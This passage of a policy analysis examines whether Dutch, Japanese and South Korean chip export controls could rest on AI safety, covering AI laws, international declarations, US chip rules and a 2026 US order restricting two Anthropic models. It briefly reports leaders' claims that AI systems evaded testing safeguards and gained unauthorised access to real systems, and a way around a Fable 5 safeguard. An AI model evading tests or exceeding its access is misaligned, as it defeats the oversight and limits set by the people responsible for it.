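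Connecting the Center and the Bureau of Industry and Security would take little reorganisation. Both belong to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick already said in his announcement that he expected them to coordinate.

### What the national laws say about catastrophe

The European Union's AI Act, which applies in the Netherlands, comes closest to the safety rationale. It defines a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. A model is presumed to belong in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

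The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks that developers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, so an American developer has the same duties as a Chinese one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties concern "high-impact" uses such as health care, energy and hiring. Developers of very large models must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling accidents. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The law does not single out catastrophic risks, and its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small sum for a company able to train such a model.

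Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law names some dangers, including crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, but sets no penalties. It describes AI as important for national security and for that reason calls for Japan to strengthen its own research and competitiveness. This reasoning is closer to the economic security policy behind Japan's "strategic indispensability" than to concern about catastrophic risks from AI.

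| Law | Catastrophic risk | Test based on computing power | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | 10²⁵ operations | Not covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | General duty to reduce the risks of very large models | 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| Japan's AI law | Not named | None | Not covered |

None of these laws restricts chips, but the European and South Korean ones use computing power as a sign of danger, which is also the assumption behind safety-based chip controls. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the number needed to reach the European threshold in 100 days is

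10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips

Reaching the South Korean threshold would take about 29,000. Export officials could use either figure. For example, they could approve lithography machines for a plant on the condition that it sell large numbers of AI chips only to operators that report every training run above the threshold.

However, passing the threshold has different consequences under these laws than under the proposed treaties. European law lets a developer train a model of any size, provided it manages the risks. The treaty that Scher and his co-authors drafted would ban training at a tenth of the European threshold, a limit DeepSeek-R1 has already passed. A government could fully support the AI Act and still consider the treaty extreme.

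In June 2026, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts told parliament that there was no limit at which AI development was banned. Her statement accurately described European law. The policy she described is aimed at developers and places no particular duties on the companies that supply chips and machines.

### Public opinion

Voters in the three allied countries are not obviously pushing their governments towards the safety rationale. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, including all three allies. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with a median of 34 percent and half of Americans.

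In a 2024 Ipsos poll, only 36 percent of Dutch respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, among the lowest figures in 32 countries. Japanese respondents were unusual in that only about a quarter said AI products made them nervous.

Both surveys asked about AI in ordinary life, but whether people like using chatbots doesn't show whether they fear a catastrophe. Neither survey asked whether people would accept lower exports in return for less risk, which a minister would need to know. Both also predate the rapid progress and security incidents of 2026.

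Pew's results on trust may matter more. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China. If the Dutch government exempted American companies from a safety rule because Washington was supervising them, it could have trouble justifying the exemption to its voters.

### The September call and the Paris Call

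By autumn 2026 some leaders were describing the danger much more plainly. On 21 September a group of them published a statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed agreed capability thresholds.

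Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, signed the call, and his government published it the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the European Commission had joined. Japan, the United States, China, Britain and France had not, and South Korea was not on the list. Governments that did not sign may still be concerned about AI risk. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

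Jetten went further than Aerdts did in June by supporting an institution that would convene governments at set thresholds. Convening governments would not in itself stop anything, but if such an institution existed, a Dutch minister deciding on a licence could refer to its findings instead of judging the danger alone.

The signatories also wanted oversight that would not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Export controls tend to widen that gap. A rule that let every country buy chips under the same safety conditions would fit their call much better than a ban on sales to listed countries.

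The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted. Its signatories committed to common methods for testing frontier models, clear responsibility for damage and faster warnings about serious incidents. The Dutch government signed it, and the version in that government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers both halves of the safety rationale. It includes misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

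Sources conflict on whether Japan signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, wrote on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for more AI safety but had not signed. The Dutch list, published a day before that article, has nine governments and includes Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the most likely explanation is that Japan joined slightly late and Ziegler used the first list.

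Takaichi sought international cooperation on AI at a France-hosted meeting, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Japan also took part in the G7 digital ministers' talks on 20 October, which led to a chair's statement on frontier AI safety. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reported that setting up a high-level expert group was one option.

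South Korea is on neither list, even though it hosted the second AI safety summit in 2024 and the Paris text refers to the commitments companies made there. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Paris summit, Feb 2025 | Call for control, Sept 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
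| Japan | Signed | Signed | No | Signed, on the Dutch list |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| United States | Signed | No | No | No |
| Britain | Signed | No | No | Signed, on the Dutch list |
| China | Signed | Signed | No | No |

The Netherlands is the only one of these six to have signed all four, and it is also the only country that can supply EUV machines. That makes these machines a very good fit for a safety-based control. HBM is a poor fit, because South Korea, which makes most of it, has been the least willing of the three allies to sign recent warnings.

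Signing the Paris Call requires little, though. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the Call was too weak, and noted that it set no shared limits on risk. The Call also does not mention chips or computing power. It affirms the responsibility of "all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role", which could include ASML and SK Hynix, but the duties that follow are for policymakers and developers.

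Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Its inclusion may turn out to matter because monitored access to chips would depend on verification. Nothing in the Call suggests that anyone had chips in mind, but governments that wanted to check what developers were doing would soon find that counting and inspecting chips is one of the few practical ways to do it.

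Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. If they did, chip controls could be based on an international agreement, as nuclear export controls are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A year is very short for that, and the agreement would probably need American support.

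Donald Trump's statements make it hard to predict whether such support would come. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

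Trump's tone on the danger of AI has changed more than his conditions for acting on it. Even when he was most open to limits, he would accept them only if the United States kept its position relative to China. The Dutch government, by contrast, has now signed two statements in which the danger does not depend on which country is ahead.

### Whether the disagreement harms chip coordination

There is little evidence so far that this disagreement has made Europeans less willing to give up sales at Washington's request. It could do so if they come to trust Washington less for dismissing a danger they fear.

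From 2022 to 2024 the American and Dutch governments largely agreed about AI risk, and both signed the Bletchley Declaration. American officials still had to press the Dutch for many months to restrict immersion lithography machines. In 2025 the Netherlands and Japan widened their control lists, after Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit had made the governments' disagreement about AI risk public. Some of this was already under way. The Dutch government had announced new controls on measuring equipment in January, a month before the summit, and it did not withdraw them in protest. Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with Washington that autumn, and both countries and the Netherlands later joined Pax Silica.

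The MATCH Act made chip relations much worse in 2026. But even after the Netherlands had signed the Paris Call, Dutch ministers' public objections were about sovereignty and ASML's sales. They could easily have accused Washington of neglecting AI safety but did not, which suggests that they did not connect chip controls with AI safety.

The closest thing to documented spillover is a dispute over digital taxes and rules for online platforms. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that had either with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The threat was not about AI safety laws, but the European Union regulates both platforms and AI, and American officials often object to the two together. If he restricted chip exports to punish European regulation, the Dutch would have another reason to replace the American parts in ASML's machines.

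Another explanation for the lack of spillover is that different ministries handle the two subjects and rarely have to reconcile them. Some evidence supports this. Japan's communications ministry published the results of the G7 talks on frontier AI, while its trade ministry runs export controls. Dutch officials file their letters on chips and on AI under different policies.

But the separation is far from complete. The Dutch foreign ministry, which handles export licences, also published the Paris Call, and Sjoerdsma was one of the ministers who presented the country's AI strategy. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of an agency that the trade ministry oversees. In Washington, the Commerce Department handles both subjects. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came three days after the Paris Call, covers computing power,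 defence, AI security and international governance, so governments can evidently discuss these subjects together when they want to.

A better explanation is that the present controls don't depend on agreement about AI safety, so disagreement about it hasn't weakened them. The Netherlands and the United States can disagree completely about the risk of losing control of AI and still agree, for military reasons, not to sell EUV machines to China.

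That would change as soon as safety became the reason for a control. If the Dutch government required inspections of data centres that buy chips from ASML's customers, including from TSMC's plant in Arizona, it would be asking an American president who opposes robust regulation at home to accept it from the Netherlands.

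## What happens when the reasons weaken or conflict

Since 2025 the United States has relaxed some chip controls on China, extended others to friendly countries, and then tightened those on China again. Each change affected one of the allies' reasons for restricting their own exports, so their reactions are some evidence of what they would do if a reason disappeared.

### Selling H200s to China

In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and more memory. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging applications case by case. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) attributes the change to greater concern for the costs and competitiveness of American companies.

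Every H200 contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of which Korean companies make. South Korea therefore had particular reason to notice that American rules keep Korean HBM out of China when it is sold on its own, but now allow it in as part of an American product. A Dutch minister could also ask why an immersion lithography machine, which might help Huawei make a weaker AI chip in a few years, is more dangerous than an H200, which works on arrival.

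A government that wants China to stay dependent on foreign chips might sell it chips but withhold the machines for making them, because China could use the machines to make its own. This reasoning supports the policy only as a way to manage a rival, not as a safety measure, since an H200 can train a dangerous model just as well as a Chinese chip of the same power.

Allied governments have said little in public about the H200, and reports of resentment come mostly from analysts such as Egan, Nie and Park. In May 2026, four months after the change, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, and called the Dutch approach "surgical". The Dutch and Japanese controls stayed in force, so the rivalry rationale can weaken in Washington without the allied controls collapsing, at least for a year.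 However, the MATCH Act was increasing American pressure on the allies during the same months.

Relations between the two leaders also improved. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third summit of the year. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. But the leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over new American restrictions issued that week, and the two governments have until 10 January to extend their trade truce. The tone between Washington and Beijing is therefore friendlier, but relations have not yet improved enough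 to free the allies to sell to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls based on AI safety would have to cover friendly countries as well as China, and the United States has tried this twice. The first attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and for the weights of some AI models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and countries it trusted.

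The rule placed the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the most favoured group. Many other friendly countries, including Poland and Switzerland, would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

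The Diffusion Rule was closer to a nonproliferation regime for AI than any other chip control so far, and the United States was the country best able to enforce one. The rule still lasted only four months, partly because the president changed. But an ally that tried something similar would face the same complaints from friendly buyers and would have far less power to resist them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

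The second attempt affected the three allies directly. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models. Mythos 5 could find security flaws in software at an expert level, and Fable 5 was a public version with added safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

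Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The letter was prompted by a way around a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find security flaws. Anthropic said the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough.

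The order was prompted by a misuse risk that did not depend on who the user was, but its official reason was foreign military intelligence. The restriction covered every foreigner, so a Dutch bank and a Chinese spy agency needed the same licence.

Lutnick began easing the order on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic pointed to new safeguards and the government's own checks. 田邉 and 新田 (2026), in *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, suggest that competition may also have mattered, because the gap between American and Chinese models was closing quickly and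 a long suspension would have cost American companies sales. If so, rivalry with China, which had helped justify the control, also helped end it.

### How the allies reacted

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026). The European Commission accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and called them a shared challenge, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, added that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

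The Dutch government's reaction is the most useful evidence here because the government accepted the danger but did not turn to export controls. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, State Secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament on 30 June that models like Mythos clearly threatened Dutch cybersecurity, and that someone would probably use such a model against Dutch interests eventually. Aerdts proposed better defences and much stronger European AI. The effect on Dutch competitiveness was small, since everyone had lost access and good alternatives remained.

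Two months later, another member of parliament asked what the government was doing to develop more technologies that, like ASML's, others depend on, so that the Netherlands would be less likely to lose access to AI. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, Aerdts (2026) referred to general plans for competitiveness and did not suggest using ASML's exports as leverage. Aerdts also confirmed that Washington had given the Dutch no warning, and said the Netherlands would work with the European Union and other middle powers to secure access to the AI it needs.

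Japan had negotiated its access with the US Treasury. On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the government and some Japanese financial institutions would be able to use Mythos, according to *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), published by Japan's Financial Services Agency. Ten days later they lost that access. At a press conference on 16 June, also published by the agency, a reporter cited a post in which Katayama had said the two finance ministries' understanding was unchanged. The Japanese government seems to have treated the order as a problem to solve quietly with the US government.

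Herald Business reported that Samsung, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency lost access to the model about ten days after getting it, before they had begun actively using it. The National Security Office coordinated the government's response. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* (2026) quotes cybersecurity professor Lim Jong-in, who argued that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner and secure access to advanced AI.

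That is close to the bargain Forethought has proposed for middle powers, and it would make chip controls a way to obtain powerful AI instead of a way to limit it. Building more European or Korean models would also need more computing power. These reactions followed a minor incident that caused no reported harm, so the allies might respond differently to a disaster. But they had seen what a dangerous model could do to their networks and that Washington could take it away, and both gave them reason to want one of their own.

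### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese developers could previously rent American chips in data centres outside China even when they could not buy them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule therefore also covers data centres in Japan and the Netherlands.

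The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is about

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. They would take just over a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The rule counts linked data centres together, as the draft treaty does. It would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, but not from running models on a moderate scale.

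*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule that adds licence requirements for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts many buyers with American headquarters. For AI safety, the rule's weakness is that it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what the customer is training. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to keep third-country data centres from undermining existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual statement for the Commerce Department to make about its own regulation.

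Enforcement was already weak. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. An ally that gives up sales to limit Chinese computing power achieves less when so many American chips reach China anyway.

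### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much American policy could change the balance of computing power. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers. In the second, Washington and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

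| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks Washington will probably end up somewhere between the two policies, because it fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. Rhodium also thinks neither policy makes much sense unless the United States closes the routes for chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental.

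The last two columns show why the scenarios matter to the allies. If American computing power in 2030 is set at 100 in every case, China would have 20 under the transactional approach, or 33 with faster Chinese production. Under strict enforcement, it would have 6 or 20. Faster production thus adds 13 or 14, about as much as strict enforcement takes away. Chinese production depends partly on Dutch and Japanese machines and on Korean memory, so the allies' controls could matter about as much as Washington's, and they would still matter if Washington chose to sell.

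The same numbers give less support to the safety rationale. The two countries' combined computing power would be 133 in the loosest case and 106 in the strictest, a reduction of about a fifth, and in the strictest case 94 percent of what remained would be American. This comparison is rough because it holds American computing power at 100 in both cases, although American companies would not build exactly as much in each. But someone who fears loss of control in any country would also want to know what happens to the American computing power.

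### When an ally keeps a control

The events of 2025 and 2026 changed several of the allies' reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. A simple condition helps to separate them. A government keeps a control as long as

security gain + safety gain + American penalties avoided > lost profit + retaliation

The two gains are what ministers think the control is worth to their own country as protection from China and as protection from an AI catastrophe. Penalties include tariffs, lost access to American technology and weaker military protection. Lost profit is what exporters would have earned from the forbidden sales, and retaliation is the harm China does in response.

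The numbers below are invented and are in billions of euros a year. They are based on the assumptions that Japan fears China most, South Korea is most exposed to American pressure, and Dutch ministers, who have signed every recent warning, care somewhat more about AI safety than the others.

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security gain | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety gain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
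| American penalties avoided | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Lost profit | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Retaliation | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Balance | +2 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Balance without the security gain | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Balance without the safety gain | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Balance without American penalties | −2 | +0.5 | −4 |
| Balance without lost profit | +5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Balance without retaliation | +3 | +4.5 | +3 |

With these numbers, all three governments keep their controls even if the safety gain disappears. The Netherlands and South Korea drop theirs without American penalties, and Japan drops its controls without the fear of China. Other numbers would give other results, but they would have to be quite different to make safety decisive for any of the three today.

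How large would the safety gain have to be to replace the other reasons? In the Dutch case it must exceed €4 billion a year. Suppose that ministers valued each life at €3 million and feared a catastrophe that would kill all 18 million people in the Netherlands. The loss would be €54 trillion, so the control would be worth keeping if it reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than

4 billion ÷ 54 trillion ≈ 1 in 13,500

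If the control removed one percent of the danger, ministers would only have to believe that the danger was about 0.7 percent a year for the safety gain to match ASML's lost sales. Some AI researchers think the danger is much higher. Ministers can look up the lost sales, but they cannot check how large the danger is or how much of it the control would remove. A minister who doubts that withholding a machine has any effect on the danger will put the safety gain at zero, even if the danger itself seems large.

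The reasons for allied controls also affect each other. If Washington stopped penalising sales to China, American toolmakers would probably return to the Chinese market as well. An allied refusal to sell would then do less for security and safety, just as the penalties disappeared. EUV machines are the main exception, since no American company could supply them.

### Détente with China

If relations between Washington and Beijing improve, the United States might stop threatening penalties, the Dutch security gain might fall to 0.5, and China might have no reason left to retaliate. In that case, the controls would bring the Dutch government a total gain of 1.5 against a lost profit of 3, so it would start granting licences. It would keep the controls only if its safety gain rose above 2.5. Lost profit might also be higher, because Chinese plants could hope to order EUV machines.

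Japan would still have its own dispute with China. If its security gain stayed at 4 and China continued to retaliate, Japan would keep its controls by a margin of 0.5. South Korea's restrictions on HBM would mostly end when the American rule did.

The Shenzhen summit suggests that a warmer relationship between the two presidents is not enough to start this process. Washington tightened its controls the week they met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a test of the détente. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the controls survive because the Dutch penalties term stays at 4 whatever the president thinks of Xi.

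### A serious AI accident

An AI accident would increase the safety gain from the controls, and a large accident is the clearest way that safety alone could become enough to sustain them. If the Dutch figure for that gain rose from 1 to 5, it would outweigh lost profit and retaliation even without the other reasons for the controls.

It depends on where the accident happens, though. If a Chinese developer lost control of a system trained on chips from a plant with ASML machines, ministers would have an obvious reason to refuse the next machine. If the developer were American, refusing China would address little of the danger that people had just witnessed. A rule that treated American and Chinese buyers alike would address more of it, but Washington might punish the Netherlands for adopting such a rule. The penalties term would change from +4 to −4, and the Dutch balance would be

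1 + 5 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −2

before counting any sales that ASML lost in Taiwan or the United States. The accident would therefore have to frighten Washington too, or at least make it willing to accept an inspection rule from an ally.

A misuse accident, such as a large cyberattack, might have mixed effects, because governments would want fewer attackers to have powerful models but would also want such models for their own defence. Aerdts warned in August that companies without access to frontier AI might in time become less able to find and repair their security flaws. A frightened government could reasonably ask for more AI chips at home while restricting machine sales to others, which would help its own security but increase the world's total computing power.

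### A pacing deal between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel doesn't limit what anyone may train, so it is still far from the proposals for pacing.

If they did reach a deal, the most important change for the allies could be smaller losses from the controls. Under a deal with inspections, ASML could sell to Chinese plants that accepted them and would lose only the sales to plants that refused. Suppose that lost profit fell from 3 to 0.5 and retaliation fell to zero. The modest Dutch safety gain of 1 would then be enough to justify keeping the control, even with no security gain and no pressure from Washington. Because the losses would be small, few people would have to be persuaded that a catastrophe was likely.

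A deal without chip inspections would have the opposite effect. The fear of a Chinese lead would fade, Washington would have less reason to penalise sales, and the allies would be asked to trust that both countries were keeping their promises. The Dutch would then face nearly the same choice as in a détente, with the added argument that the danger was already under control.

### An America that cites safety while selling to China

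In the last case, American officials ask allies to withhold chipmaking machines from China because advanced AI is dangerous, while letting American companies sell AI chips there. Parts of this have already happened. In the first half of 2026, the United States eased chip sales to China and then cut allied citizens off from two American models. The official reasons concerned military intelligence more than AI safety, but an ally could see that a Chinese company might get an H200 chip in the same month that a Dutch bank lost access to Mythos.

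The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the June order reinforced a European view that the United States is unreliable. The way Washington made the decision probably added to that impression. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A government hearing a safety argument from Washington will want to know whether it rests on technical evidence that several agencies have examined or on a letter that may be withdrawn in three weeks.

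Mixed behaviour like this would reduce both gains. Chinese companies would get computing power from Nvidia that their own plants could not supply, so an allied refusal would prevent less. Suppose the Dutch security and safety gains each fell to 0.5. The left side would total 5, still more than the 4 on the right, so the Dutch would keep the control. But 4 of the 5 would come from fear of American penalties, so the Dutch would drop the control if those penalties fell by more than a quarter.

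The ally would also have learned to distrust the safety argument. If a real danger appeared a few years later, officials in The Hague or Tokyo might remember that Washington had used the same words to protect American sales, just as South Koreans doubted Japan's security reasons in 2019. An ally that takes the danger seriously would be wise to commission its own assessment and publish its own test for buyers. If the United States then decided to sell H200s, the ally would have reason to apply that test to the plants and data centres that receive them, but the American decision would not determine whether the next EUV machine could leave the Netherlands.
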